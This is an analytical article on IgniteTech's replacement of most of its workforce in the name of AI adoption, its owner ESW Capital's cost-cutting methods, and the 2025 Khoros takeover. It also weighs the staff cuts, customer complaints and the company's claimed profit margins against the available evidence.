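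A more serious problem is that the ranking measured how much people used AI rather than how well they did their jobs. Vaughan told Ellis that some of those who left had been model, productive employees. So he knowingly gave up good performers because he believed the way they worked would soon be worth little. That might have been a reasonable decision, but it means a low rank is no evidence that somebody was bad at the job.

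Ellis also reported that employees had to post on X as well as Slack about what they were learning. Posts on X are public, so they advertised the company's new direction in addition to showing effort. An engineer with doubts about AI might have been willing to experiment with it but reluctant to praise it in public.

IgniteTech lists Ellis's article among its company news and describes it as offering Vaughan's insights into the "AI transformation journey". This suggests that the company accepts his description of its method, or at least isn't embarrassed by it.

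### The product chief who objected

Greg Coyle, IgniteTech's former chief product officer, is the only former employee the main press accounts quote by name. According to The Org's *Greg Coyle*, his profile on a site that lists companies' staff, he was responsible for product innovation across the whole portfolio, so he would have had a large part in deciding how IgniteTech's products used AI.

Coyle told Ellis that he had believed AI could improve those products and add new features. He objected to the widespread cuts, especially while the technology was still immature. He considered the "rapid culling" of a workforce dangerous, because the business would be in trouble if the AI plan failed. In late 2023, after a round of cuts, he argued against an AI mandate at an executive meeting. He felt the company was pushing people out without working strategically. By his account, IgniteTech fired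 him a few months later.

Vaughan described Coyle's departure as a tough one and counted him among the people resisting the mandate. Coyle did oppose the mandate, but not AI, which he said was coming "whether we like it or not". He rejected what he called a "brute force, across-the-board approach". So what Vaughan called "resistance" included at least one person who agreed with him about the technology but not about how to run the company. In the terms used by Arslanian, the leadership consultant, Coyle sounds more like a challenger than a detractor.

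As a fired executive, Coyle has reasons to present himself as the prudent one. But Vaughan does not seem to dispute the main facts, and Coyle's account supports the evidence that the cuts began well before AI Mondays. It is less useful for judging how fairly the company treated everyone else. Many chief executives would part with a deputy who opposed their main strategy, however good the deputy's arguments were. Engineers or accountants who lost their jobs over a self-assessment were in a different position, and none of them gives an account in these articles.

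Ellis's report also shows how the company lost a chance to hear objections. Coyle's warning was about the speed of the cuts, which executives could support or oppose however enthusiastic they were about AI. After he left, the remaining executives had good reason to keep similar doubts to themselves.

### The new staff and the new structure

Vaughan said a "massive, aggressive hiring spree" followed in 2024, when people were still leaving. He told Lichtenberg that things inside the company were "upside down" and that "we didn't really quite know where we were or who we were yet". IgniteTech still had to deliver software and support its customers during this time.

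The company gave new recruits the title of AI innovation specialist, followed by their department, such as finance, marketing or customer success. Vaughan explained on the podcast that the title made clear to a new finance employee that the job was AI work in finance. He also said that in interviews he relied on the question "What's on your AI tool belt?" Many candidates answered that they mostly used ChatGPT. Vaughan considered that a reasonable start but wanted more depth and better knowledge of the available tools.

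This method is a good way to find people who already like AI tools, which was Vaughan's purpose. He told Lichtenberg that IgniteTech ended up hiring people who were "already of the same mind". But the method doesn't show whether a candidate understands accounting or can maintain a 15-year-old program. The company presumably tested for such skills separately, but Vaughan's public account of the hiring is almost entirely about AI.

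He credited a couple of key hires with helping the company through this period, starting with Thibault Bridel-Bertomeu, who became chief AI officer. Bridel-Bertomeu has a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of how liquids and gases move, and had co-founded a company that made engineering software for the aerospace industry. A company biography, Khoros' *Thibault Bridel-Bertomeu*, dates his arrival to February 2024. The replacement was nearly over by then, so he can't have had much to do with its first two rounds.

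Vaughan said on the podcast that IgniteTech hired Bridel-Bertomeu as a senior vice president of product and then "transformed" him into its chief AI officer. Coyle lost his job as head of product a few months after late 2023, at about the time Bridel-Bertomeu arrived. Bridel-Bertomeu may have taken over some of Coyle's work, although this isn't in any of the accounts.

His appointment led to a reorganisation that Vaughan called "somewhat unusual". According to Lichtenberg, every division came to report to the AI organisation, but Vaughan described a milder arrangement on the podcast. Finance staff, for example, still reported to the chief financial officer, who told them what needed doing. They then took their plans to the AI organisation, which might point out that somebody had already written a suitable tool and help them use it.

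When every department builds its own AI tools, several may pay to solve the same problem, and none learns from the others. Lichtenberg cited Writer's finding that 71% of senior executives said their companies were creating AI applications in silos. IgniteTech's arrangement avoids this, and because its AI organisation also builds products for customers, it can reuse the same techniques inside the company. Vaughan gave the example of a new salesperson who uses AI to analyse transcripts of past customer calls and is ready in two days instead of two weeks.

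A central team has drawbacks too. It can become a bottleneck and may know little about accounting or sales. A company could also set up such a team without replacing its staff. Brotman, one of the podcast's hosts, compared the team to the AI councils that he and Sack recommend to companies. IgniteTech's employees worked without this help for most of 2023, and those who left in the earlier rounds never had it.

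### ESW Capital's usual method

IgniteTech's owner, ESW Capital, had been replacing the staff of software companies long before ChatGPT. Joe Liemandt, a Texas billionaire, controls the firm. ESW had bought more than 100 companies over a couple of decades, at prices from less than $1 million to at least $460 million, according to *Small Software Companies Find a Home with ESW Capital*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

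Businesses that depend on an old program often find it costly and risky to switch. A company that buys such a program can therefore cut the cost of running it and still collect most of the revenue for years, as long as it keeps the program working. ESW also gives customers another reason to stay by offering its programs together in a Netflix-like subscription.

Nathan Vardi investigated the group for Forbes in 2018. The article's headline accused Liemandt of creating a "global software sweatshop". Vardi described how ESW bought software companies, dismissed much of their staff and used remote contractors found around the world by its recruiting business, Crossover. Crossover paid the same rate worldwide for each kind of job. C++ programmers earned $15 an hour, or about $30,000 a year. Crossover monitored the contractors with software that took screenshots and webcam photographs.

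The research firm Forrester gave a similar description after Jigsaw, another part of the ESW portfolio, bought Influitive, whose software helps companies get recommendations from their customers. Forrester's *What To Do Next About Your Customer Advocacy Platform* calls ESW a private equity firm known for a "profitability playbook of cost-cutting, offshoring, and reconsidering business models and pricing". Layoffs at Influitive "arrived quickly". Forrester was writing for customers deciding whether to look for another supplier, and it mentioned no resistance to AI among Influitive's staff.

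The group describes its method more kindly. IgniteTech says the business unit that takes over a newly bought company stabilises it, then strengthens it with the group's "world-class, scalable centralized services". RemoteU's *ESW Capital Factory Fundamentals*, an introduction for the group's workers, names two sources of competitive advantage: Crossover, which supplies "the best talent around the world", and the Central Factory, which gains economies of scale by doing operational work for all the business units. Each business unit otherwise runs independently.

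These texts do not mention layoffs, but the group's job adverts come closer to what Vardi and Forrester described. An undated advert on the job site Remote OK sought a senior vice president to manage 5 to 15 vice presidents at ESW or an affiliate, who would help turn "acquired engineering teams into an effective and efficient global model". A team can become global without layoffs, but it would be hard to do this cheaply while keeping all the original engineers.

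IgniteTech also used the group's methods. An older IgniteTech recruitment page describes a remote team that "spans the entire globe" and was "hired after rigorous assessments". It lists the tracking of working hours as a form of transparency. The page probably dates from 2020 or 2021, because it credits the company's owner with "over 32 years" of experience and ESW dates its start to 1988. So IgniteTech was already using assessment scores, remote recruits and close measurement of work before Vaughan had his idea about AI.

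The reorganisation also has a precedent in the group's Central Factory, which serves every business unit much as Vaughan's AI organisation serves every department. Crossover has adopted the new vocabulary and now invites people to join a community of "AI-first remote workers".

### Resistance to AI or the group's usual practice

Vaughan says that resistance to AI caused the replacement, and that IgniteTech would have kept its staff if they had accepted AI. A more suspicious reader may think that IgniteTech replaced its staff because ESW companies usually do, and that only the stated reason, AI, was new.

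Vaughan's own statements are some of the best support for the suspicious reading. After IgniteTech bought Khoros in May 2025, AdTech Today's *IgniteTech Launches Next Phase for Khoros, Centered on AI and Customer Leadership* quoted him as promising "the same operating discipline we've used to successfully transform dozens of enterprise software companies". The group cannot have transformed dozens of companies since ChatGPT came out by spending a year persuading each workforce to use AI. Vaughan wrote in *IgniteTech acquired Khoros to rebuild it* that the "full operating reset" at Khoros took four weeks. The low number of outright refusals also suggests that most of the departures had another cause.

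But the usual practice does not explain everything that happened in 2023. A company that only wanted cheaper staff could have let people go at the start, as ESW companies had often done, without first giving everyone tool allowances, a prize contest and thirteen days of paid training. Vaughan might have staged the training to justify cuts he had already planned, but that would have been expensive, and few people outside the company were following it in early 2023.

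The savings from offshoring were probably also smaller than usual. ESW's method saves the most money just after an acquisition, when the company's original staff are still in expensive places. IgniteTech already had a remote, worldwide workforce several years before the replacement. Unless many of the people who left had come from recent acquisitions or had kept their old salaries, replacing them with other remote workers would not have saved much. People who know AI tools well may even have cost more.

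Coyle's account also supports Vaughan on this point. Coyle had been at the company for years, knew how the group operated and had no reason to protect the man who fired him. In Ellis's report, he attributes the cuts to a reckless AI strategy and does not suggest that AI was an excuse for saving money. He may have said more than Ellis printed, and a chief product officer may not be told everything about costs. Still, he was in a good position to notice if the AI programme had been a pretence.

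The most likely explanation combines the two readings. Vaughan seems to have believed what he said about AI, and the scoring system determined at least in part who left. The group's habits probably explain why the cuts went so far. Most companies would hesitate to replace four-fifths of their staff in a year, because they would not know how to recruit so many people or keep their products running in the meantime. IgniteTech belonged to a group that had done both many times and owned a recruiting business. Its managers could therefore treat replacement as a normal option, while managers elsewhere might have given slow learners another year.

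Company records could settle how much each cause contributed. The table shows what to look for.

| Evidence | If resistance to AI was the main cause | If usual practice was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover at IgniteTech from 2019 to 2022 | Much lower than in 2023 | Already high |
| Turnover at other ESW companies in 2023 | Lower, unless they had similar AI programmes | About as high |
| Pay of new staff in the same jobs | Similar or higher | Clearly lower |
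| AI scores of those who left | Low in nearly every case | Often no lower than those of people who stayed |
| AI scores of well-paid and low-paid leavers | About the same | Higher among the well-paid |

IgniteTech's turnover before 2023 would be the most useful of these figures. Suppose a company of 500 lost 50 people a year before its AI programme and 400 during it. The programme could then account for up to 350 departures. If the company had already been losing 250 a year, the programme could account for only about 150 of the 400, even if every dismissal letter mentioned AI.

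The AI scores are harder to interpret, because a low score might reflect resistance, poor training or a job in which AI was of little use. They would still show whether the company followed its own ranking. If many highly paid employees with good scores had to leave while lower-paid colleagues with worse scores stayed, cost must have influenced who was dismissed.

Outsiders cannot see the scores, but they may be able to compare pay. IgniteTech promised a "transparent compensation structure" on its old recruitment page, and other sites often keep copies of job adverts. Comparing adverts for similar jobs from before and after 2023 would show whether an AI innovation specialist in finance or engineering earned less than the person who used to do the work.

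## The repeat at Khoros in 2025

In the early summer of 2025 IgniteTech replaced staff at a second company, Khoros, and this time it took weeks. Khoros sells software for running online forums, where a firm's customers answer one another's questions, and for handling complaints on social media. IgniteTech (2025) announced the purchase on May 27 and said Khoros had 2,000 corporate customers, including a third of the Fortune 100.

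### The four-week reset

Most of what is known about the staff changes comes from *IgniteTech acquired Khoros to rebuild it*, which Vaughan wrote four weeks after the purchase to answer speculation about staffing and the future of the products. By his account, the company held hundreds of one-to-one conversations with Khoros employees around the world, and everyone got "a clear answer" at the same time. Some people left with severance pay, while others stayed on in transition roles, with a bonus pool, to pass on what they knew. IgniteTech paid INTOO, a firm that helps people find new jobs, to assist every employee, and it encouraged those in transition roles to look for their next job while still under contract. Vaughan gave no amounts, so it is unclear how generous the terms were.

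He also didn't say how many people left, but his wording suggests that few kept their jobs. He described only two groups, people who left at once and people in temporary roles. He added that "every Khoros employee" was encouraged to apply for the new posts, which people whose jobs were safe would have had little need to do. If hardly anyone stayed without reapplying, the share replaced at Khoros may have been higher than the 80% at IgniteTech.

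The copy of the post that CoryD put up in Khoros's customer forum lacks the sentence about every employee, though both versions end by inviting former team members to apply. CoryD's account is now labeled "Khoros Alumni".

Recruitment through Crossover was "live when the deal closed," Vaughan wrote, and some of the new hires were at work four weeks later. IgniteTech was therefore looking for new staff before it could have finished talking to the existing ones.

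| | IgniteTech, 2023–24 | Khoros, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A meeting to announce the AI strategy | The purchase, with recruitment from the same day |
| Training before people left | Allowances, courses and a contest; AI Mondays for those still there in 2024 | None mentioned |
| How the company chose who would leave | Refusals, a ranking by AI use, then proficiency | Not explained |
| How an employee could stay | Improve at using AI | Apply for a new post |
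| Arrival of new staff | Mostly in 2024 | Within four weeks |
| Time taken | About a year | Four weeks, plus the transition roles |

### Replacement without a training year

The dates make it unlikely that a training programme took place and Vaughan, who was writing mainly for customers, left it out. Only 22 days, including three Mondays, passed between IgniteTech's announcement of the purchase and the layoff notice Khoros filed on June 18. LayoffTracker's *Khoros LLC* puts the layoffs at 116 employees in Austin. IgniteTech may have trained some of the people who stayed, but it had no time to give the rest anything like the 2023 programme.

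Wilson's article for the trade publication CX Today, *After Its IgniteTech Acquisition, Khoros Unveils Aurora AI and Iris AI* (2026), gives the same order of events. It lists workforce reductions, severance and transition planning within the four weeks and mentions no training. But it relies heavily on IgniteTech's statements, so it is barely an independent source.

The sequence at Khoros was thus close to the one Vaughan endorsed in Aspen in June 2026, when he said he would have started by replacing people. He had done so at Khoros a year earlier, before Fortune published his warning, "I do not recommend that at all", in August 2025. He may have meant the warning for executives who want to replace people they have employed for years, since staff at a newly bought company half expect an upheaval. But an executive who read it would not have guessed that he had just carried out another large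 replacement.

The Khoros layoffs did not match the advice he gave on AI First with Adam and Andy, though. There he suggested testing or interviewing staff to find out who supported the change before deciding whom to keep. Khoros employees apparently lost their jobs first and could take Crossover's tests afterwards if they wanted to come back. That method assesses only people who apply, so IgniteTech would lose good employees who found other jobs or resented having to reapply, without learning how well they worked with AI.

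Vaughan did not accuse Khoros's staff of resisting AI either. IgniteTech had owned the company for only a few weeks, so they had had little opportunity to resist. Some of them had been selling and supporting AI features for years. In May 2024, a marketing manager called Khoros's AI-powered customer service product "exceptional" on *Khoros Communities Reviews*, a page on the software review site G2. This doesn't show that Khoros's engineers used AI to write code, but the staff had not rejected the technology.

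Vaughan instead presented the reset as routine, calling it "the model we've used to rebuild more than 150 companies". "We" presumably means the whole ESW group. Wilson repeats the figure but describes the playbook as rebuilding companies "with AI at the centre", which can't be true of most of them, since they must have been rebuilt before ChatGPT.

The AI-first job descriptions were new, and Vaughan may have believed that Khoros needed different people to build AI products. But he reached that view without seeing how the existing staff responded to training, so Khoros can't count as a second case of a workforce that refused AI. It also weakens his explanation for the replacements at IgniteTech, because it shows that the group would replace a workforce on this scale even when nobody had refused AI.

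Saving money is another possible reason for the cuts. Vaughan wrote that IgniteTech had been profitable for years, "unlike many companies we acquire", and that it did not have to put off support upgrades while waiting for investors. He did not say that Khoros was losing money, though readers could easily infer it. If it was, cutting the payroll would have been an obvious first step for any buyer.

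### What customers said about support

Vaughan's post was partly a reply to critics. He wrote that he had seen posts from "passionate community leaders" and that nobody writes at such length about a platform without caring about it. He promised continued support for Classic, the older version of the forum software, and said nobody would have to move to a new version until it was "measurably better". Hundreds of customers had attended two webinars. He asked them to influence the company's direction and hold it accountable.

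The post drew 26 comments in the customer forum. In one, BenN, the senior vice president in charge of technical product management for the forum software, explained that an acquisition disrupts software releases because the new owner needs a stable version to start from. BenN said fixes would come within weeks, starting with security problems, and signed off with "Written without AI".

Customers welcomed the reply's candour but had several complaints. CyJervis thought it came a couple of months late and complained of "massive layoffs leading to loss of knowledge / support strength". The new customer success managers, clients' regular contacts at the company, admitted that they knew nothing about the products. Some customers were still waiting for answers to questions from the webinar. Another customer, jecollins, asked when Khoros would start dealing with production defects again, since progress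 on Aurora, its newer forum software, seemed to have stopped.

GreyFox went through Vaughan's promises one at a time and said the only "real execution" so far was a support portal that had made it harder to get help. The "team that's listening" had replaced a manager who had worked with GreyFox's company since its forum opened, and the new one knew nothing of its history. Customers were trying to hold IgniteTech accountable, but its leaders answered emails with AI bots or dismissed them. GreyFox added that customers could hardly influence a direction that IgniteTech had fixed before consulting them.

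Vaughan had cited "deep updates" to Jive, another community product, as proof that IgniteTech invests in old products. BenN, an executive who had worked on Jive for a couple of years, had confirmed the updates, which included new versions of the main software libraries and the merger of two separate code bases. But BenN had also admitted that Jive had been "gutted and neglected for a long time, something we are now suffering for". BenN did not say who was responsible. GreyFox assumed it was IgniteTech and found this alarming, because customers believed the same thing was happening to Khoros.

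BenN's statement is stronger evidence than the complaints because BenN had good reason to reassure customers instead. It also suggests that the harm from neglecting an old product can take years to appear, so a company that loses the people who understand its software may look healthy for some time.

Reviews elsewhere described similar problems. In August 2025, a director of community gave Khoros two stars out of five on *Khoros Communities*, a page of customer ratings collected by the research firm Gartner. A comment there, apparently by the same person, describes having four customer success managers in a short time, the latest of whom did not know the client's product because of the acquisition. The reviewer also complained that Khoros regularly closed bug reports without fixing the bugs. IgniteTech may not be to blame for all of this, since the first changes of manager may have come before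 the sale.

In July an anonymous reviewer on G2 gave Khoros zero stars and wrote that the new owner had "fired all the staff" and handed support to AI. That is an exaggeration, as Khoros still had people in transition roles and GreyFox's new contact was evidently human. Four months earlier, another anonymous customer had praised the account team for responding quickly to problems with Aurora. Khoros's average rating on G2, 4.1 out of 5, is little help here because most of the reviews predate the sale.

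Unhappy customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and the same person may have complained on more than one site. A handful of complaints among 2,000 customers can't show how common the problems were. But the complaints consistently describe clients losing contacts who knew their forums and getting replacements who had to start from nothing. The bonus pool for passing on knowledge was supposed to prevent this.

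Communication had not improved much by July, when IgniteTech announced the "next phase" for Khoros. Replying to a copy of the announcement in Khoros's customer forum, one customer wrote that the supposed rebuild sounded more like improvements with AI bolted on, and that they knew of nobody the company was consulting "in a meaningful way". Another asked IgniteTech to post important news in the forum instead of sending customers to a press release site. The company replied that it would soon give more detail in the forum.

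### The relaunch of April 2026

IgniteTech originally planned to add AI features to the existing products. It promised that an AI assistant would be answering forum questions by the middle of the third quarter of 2025, and that tools for monitoring chatbots' answers about a brand would follow by the end of the year.

By Wilson's account, the plan changed after X, formerly Twitter, cut off the access that Khoros's social media products relied on. IgniteTech's AI team built a replacement that could read and write posts, had it working for customers in under ten days and gave it to them free. The company then saw less point in patching the old code and decided on a larger rebuild.

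Khoros launched the result on April 10, starting with Aurora AI, which it called "not an upgrade" but a new platform for customer forums (Khoros, 2026). The name is confusing because Khoros already had forum software called Aurora before the company was sold. Aurora AI is meant to keep forums active "without manual moderation". In May 2025 IgniteTech had promised that AI would assist its customers' community managers and leave them in control.

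Khoros launched Iris AI, for social media and customer service, a day later. In *Khoros Launches Iris AI*, Khoros (2026) quoted Vaughan as saying that the company had turned more than 15 years of accumulated problems in several products' code into "one cohesive, AI-generated codebase" in less than a year. He also called Iris AI a new platform "from the neck up" that needs no data transfer, which suggests that the underlying data systems changed little.

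Rebuilding so much software within a year is impressive if it works well, and coding agents make the claim believable. The rebuild is weaker evidence that replacing the staff was necessary. The tool for X was a small product written from scratch, the kind of job AI was already helping ordinary programmers with in 2023, and Khoros's former engineers never had the chance to try the rebuild with the same agents.

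Khoros also reported that, since the sale, ticket resolution had risen from 5% to 60%, the backlog of support requests had fallen by 82% and downtime had fallen by 97%. It did not define ticket resolution. The term probably means the share of requests that AI settles without human help, because a company that resolved only 5% of all requests would struggle to keep its customers.

The backlog figure depends on when the count began. Suppose Khoros had 1,000 open requests before the sale and 3,000 after the layoffs, when its new staff were still learning the products. A fall of 82% from the peak would leave 540. That is only 46% fewer than before the sale, and part of the fall would come from clearing requests that the reset had caused. Closing bug reports without fixing them, as the reviewer on Gartner's page described, would also shrink the backlog. Khoros gave no starting point for the downtime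 figure either.

There is hardly any independent evidence of how customers received the new products. Wilson's article is enthusiastic but quotes no customer. Its quotation from Tranquill, Khoros's former chief executive, comes from the announcement of the sale almost eleven months earlier, though it looks like an endorsement of the new platforms. A five-star review on Gartner's page dates from February 2026, two months before the launch. Khoros said it had shown customers working previews for months and changed the products in response, which would answer GreyFox's complaint about influence, but it named none of those customers.

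In November 2026, IgniteTech (2026) announced that it was bringing AI-run software development to its enterprise customers, under a headline about AI that "Fixes, Tests and Ships Around the Clock". Slow fixes were among the main complaints of 2025, so customers should be able to tell fairly soon whether it works.

### Customers who moved to other suppliers

At least one large customer has left. PTC (2026), which makes software for industrial design, told its forum users in February that it was moving from Khoros to a rival, Gainsight. Users would lose their private messages and have to resubscribe to discussions, and staff would have to restore some videos by hand. PTC gave no reason for leaving and announced the move before the relaunch.

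Two more companies announced moves planned for after the relaunch. Esri, which makes mapping software, said it had outgrown its old forum platform and aimed to open on a new one on August 24, 2026. It skipped the usual testing by users because of an "unavoidably short timeline", but didn't say why the timeline was short. At the software company Dynatrace, GosiaMurawska of the community team told users that the current platform had "stopped keeping up" and that their forum would move to Discourse, another rival, around the end of October. Neither company named its old supplier, but both forums award "kudos", Khoros's word for likes, so they were probably Khoros customers too.

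Rivals quickly took advantage. Discourse's *Webinar* explained to Khoros customers how to switch. Turf, which also sells community software, has told potential buyers that Khoros is closing its forum platform and that most customers seem to be leaving. Turf cites only unnamed customers, and Khoros has launched a new forum product, so Turf's claims are best treated as rumour.

Three departures are too few to show that the staff changes drove customers away. If Khoros normally lost 5% of its 2,000 customers a year, 100 would have left in the first year under any owner. Large companies also tend to sign contracts for several years and need months to move a forum, so many that decided to leave in the summer of 2025 would not have left before 2026 or 2027. Khoros does not publish its renewal rate, which would show whether losses have risen.

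## What the profits and new products show

Vaughan's main evidence that the replacement worked comes from IgniteTech, where the new staff have had longer to show results than at Khoros. Fortune reviewed headcount figures for the 80% claim, but Lichtenberg cites Vaughan for the financial results and does not mention seeing any accounts.

| Result | Who reported it | What it measures | Outside confirmation |
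|---|---|---|---|
| "Near 75% Ebitda" for 2024 | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg | Profit before certain costs, as a share of revenue | None published |
| Revenue in nine figures | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg | Size: at least $100 million a year | None published; Futurism gives a much lower figure |
| Two patent-pending AI products by the end of 2024 | Lichtenberg | Launches | None published for sales |
| Three new AI products in 24 months | IgniteTech, June 2026 | Launches | None published for sales |
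| Customer-ready products in as little as four days | Vaughan, to Lichtenberg | The fastest case | None published |
| Growing headcount | Vaughan, in a statement to Fortune in early 2026 | Number of employees | None published |

Other outlets made these results sound more like improvements than Lichtenberg's article did. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that profits had "reportedly increased", but Lichtenberg gives a margin only for 2024, with no earlier figure for comparison. IBTimes UK reported Vaughan as saying that the restructuring had raised productivity across the business, but gave no figures.

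The headcount is weak evidence of whether the replacement worked. In 2025 IgniteTech took over a company with 2,000 customers and then recruited people to run it, so its headcount would probably have grown that year whatever its staff thought of AI. The growth does count against the idea that Vaughan was simply shrinking the company.

### How a company reaches 75%

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It is roughly what a company has left after paying for its day-to-day operations. Vaughan must have meant the EBITDA margin, which is that amount as a share of revenue:

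EBITDA margin = (revenue − operating costs) ÷ revenue

Operating costs here leave out depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of past purchases over several years. The table shows three ways a made-up company could raise its margin from 60% to 75%.

| | Revenue | Operating costs | EBITDA | EBITDA margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Costs fall, revenue stays the same | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
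| Revenue grows, costs stay the same | 160 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| Revenue falls, costs fall further | 80 | 20 | 60 | 75% |

In the second row, the company has cut its costs from 40 to 25 without launching a product or working any faster. To reach the same margin through growth alone, it would need 60% more revenue. In the last row, it has lost a fifth of its revenue and its profit is no higher than at the start, yet its margin is 75%. Vaughan's figure is consistent with all three cases.

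The measure also makes companies that grow by buying others look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out the interest on any money they borrow for acquisitions and the gradual write-off of much of the purchase price. IgniteTech's margin also depends on how much its owner, ESW Capital, charges it for services run centrally for the whole group, and nobody outside the group knows that amount. If IgniteTech had revenue of 100 and other costs of 20, it would report a margin of 75% if the charge were 5 and 65% if it were 15.

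Despite the wording of Lichtenberg's article, IgniteTech bought Khoros only in May 2025. The 2024 margin therefore includes none of the severance pay or other costs of the reset at Khoros, and it isn't evidence that the company stayed this profitable while absorbing a large acquisition. Vaughan has not given a margin for 2025.

Still, 2024 was a hard year to do well in, because it included the last round of departures and most of the hiring. If the profit margin is accurate, the upheaval did not cause the short-term ruin that Greg Coyle, the dismissed product chief, had feared.

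### What other software companies earn

A margin of 75% is far above what software companies normally report. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide* puts the EBITDA margin of listed companies that sell software subscriptions to businesses at 16.7% in 2024 and 19.8% in 2025. The segment with the highest margin, which includes finance and payroll software, reached 30.1% in 2025. Margins were not very different before generative AI. BCG's *Cracking the Code in Private Equity Software Deals* gives 25% to 33% for the largest listed software companies in 2017.

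Listed companies spend heavily on sales and new products because their investors want growth, so a company that grows by acquisition is a fairer comparison for IgniteTech. One such company, ECI Software of Fort Worth, had a margin of 41% to 42% in 2024 on revenue of more than $550 million, according to ION Analytics, and its revenue was growing by 11% a year.

It is harder to tell whether 75% is unusual for ESW, because nearly all its companies are private. The best public comparison from before 2023 is Optiva, a listed Canadian company that makes billing software for telecoms firms. ESW took control of it in early 2017, when it was still called Redknee, and made Danielle Royston, a long-time ESW employee, its chief executive.

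Redknee (2017) announced a $60 million restructuring that February and did not publish a target for its EBITDA margin. It said it would stop reporting measures, including EBITDA, that international accounting standards do not define, and would concentrate on net income and free cash flow. Those two figures would also be more informative than EBITDA about IgniteTech, since net income is calculated after interest and amortisation, and free cash flow shows how much cash the business generates.

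ChapterTwelveCapital (2021), an investor writing on a site where fund managers share ideas, reported in *OPTIVA INC* that revenue kept falling under ESW while restructuring raised margins, much as in the last row of the table above. By May 2021 annual revenue was running at $64 million, a little over half of the $120 million on which Redknee had based its restructuring. The adjusted EBITDA margin, which usually leaves out one-off costs, had been 20% to 30% in recent quarters. The investor had a stake in Optiva and a reason to blame its former owner, but the drop in revenue is too large to be explained by bias.

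Either AI or differences between the two businesses could explain why IgniteTech reached 75% and Optiva only 20% to 30%. The comparison supports Vaughan if Optiva's figures show what ESW's usual method produces, because AI is then an obvious candidate for the rest. But Optiva was a troubled company with a lot of costly service work, and ESW had lost control of it by the time of those figures. IgniteTech owns dozens of old products whose customers pay every year and which may need little further development. It could have been earning far more than Optiva before its staff used ChatGPT.

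A 2025 profile of Joe Liemandt, who controls ESW, also suggests that the group was very profitable without AI, though it gives no profit margins. Colossus, a business magazine, reported that Liemandt has taken $1 billion out of the group since 2022 to fund AI products for schools. It also reported that he divides software companies into those "built to last" and those "built to die", and that ESW bought the second kind and cut their research and staff.

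### How large the company is

Wilkins called IgniteTech a "$26 million software firm" without naming a source or saying whether the figure was revenue or market value. Nine-figure revenue would be at least $100 million, nearly four times as much.

Company databases don't help much. ATDb, which compiles its entries automatically, estimates revenue of $200 million to $500 million, but it treats IgniteTech as the umbrella brand for ESW's whole software business, including sister companies such as Aurea and Trilogy. iDataLabs' *About ESW Capital* puts the revenue of ESW, IgniteTech's owner, at only $10 million to $50 million. Futurism's number may have come from a similar source.

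By a rough calculation, revenue of $26 million does not fit the rest of Vaughan's account. At a margin of 75%, operating costs would be $6.5 million. Colossus reports that the lowest salary tier at Crossover, the group's recruiting business, is $60,000 a year. At that rate, $6.5 million would pay 108 people and leave nothing for servers or software, but Vaughan says he employs hundreds. With revenue of $100 million, costs would be $25 million, enough to pay about 400 people on the lowest tier.

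So either the revenue is well above $26 million or Vaughan has exaggerated the margin or the number of staff. Higher revenue seems most likely, but his own revenue figure may be too high. On AI First with Adam and Andy, he gave a range starting at $100 million for IgniteTech and GFI Software combined. If he was also counting both companies when he spoke to Lichtenberg, IgniteTech's revenue alone might be below $100 million.

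### The new products

IgniteTech had launched two AI products by the end of 2024, MyPersonas and Eloquens AI. Lichtenberg describes Eloquens AI as a platform for AI-based email automation. Bitscale's *IgniteTech*, a profile on a company-data site, says the two products automate routine tasks under human oversight. A third product, Adminio AI, followed in February 2026. Its name suggests administrative work, but IgniteTech's June 2026 release, which counted "three net-new AI products in 24 months", does not explain what the product does.

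IgniteTech calls all three "patent-pending", which means only that a company has applied for a patent. The term does not show that an examiner has found the invention new or that anybody wants to buy it.

There is little evidence that the three new products have customers. The June 2026 release names none and gives no revenue from the products. In mid-2025, at least six months after the first two launches, IgniteTech's *THE THREE PILLARS OF OUR CORPORATE VISION* featured a success story about a client, WWT, that had sped up its recruitment with Sococo, one of the company's older products. Companies often need a year or more to find a client willing to appear in advertising, so the use of an older example does not show that nobody was buying the new products. But the new products can hardly explain the margin for 2024, because they were on sale for at most part of that year.

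Adding AI to old products may matter more to the business, since those products bring in most of the money. Bitscale reports that IgniteTech has put a tool called AI CoPilot into 12 of its more than 35 products, but in a June 2026 release the company claims AI capabilities "across its entire portfolio". Bitscale's profile may be out of date, or the company may be counting very small features.

Vaughan also told Lichtenberg that the company could build customer-ready products in as little as four days. Its three new products in 24 months average one every eight months, which is a better guide to how often IgniteTech brings something new to market. Both figures can be true, because four days is the fastest case and may refer to small additions or tools for a single customer. The company was also rebuilding Khoros's software for part of the 24 months, and it does not count the results, Iris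 AI and Aurora AI, among the three.

Lichtenberg calls four days "an unthinkable timeline in the old regime". That is probably right, but the old staff were not asked to invent much. ESW companies mostly bought products and kept them running, and the group had a habit of cutting research. When Vaughan decided that IgniteTech should develop its own AI products, he changed the strategy as well as the staff, and either change could have led to the launches.

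### Better tools or different people

AI tools improved so much between 2023 and 2026 that almost any software company could have sped up. In METR's trials, AI slowed programmers down in early 2025 but seemed to speed them up a year later, when they had better software but had not been replaced.

In its latest announcement, in November 2026, IgniteTech described a system that takes a customer's bug report, fixes the fault, tests the repair, ships it and tells the customer. The company said the system is "not an AI assistant". If it works as described, the speed of a repair depends less on the engineers than it did in 2023. People still had to build and supervise the system, and those who like AI may be better at that.

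Four weeks later, on December 1, GFI Software, which Vaughan also runs, similarly announced that its AI had delivered dozens of fixes in under six weeks (GFI Software, 2026). It is hard to say whether that is fast without knowing how difficult the faults were. Thirty-six fixes in six weeks would be six a week, which a few engineers could manage by hand if the faults were simple.

Other companies make comparable claims. Trilogy, a sister company of IgniteTech, says generative AI has cut its release cycles in half. Companies outside the group can buy such tools ready-made. *Opsera relaunches as AI-native software factory platform* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 enterprise projects use the development platform of Opsera, a software supplier. The platform captures the business logic of old programs so that customers can overhaul them, which is close to what IgniteTech did at Khoros.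 These are suppliers' figures, and some of the customers may have replaced staff too, but it is unlikely that all of them first replaced four-fifths of their workforce.

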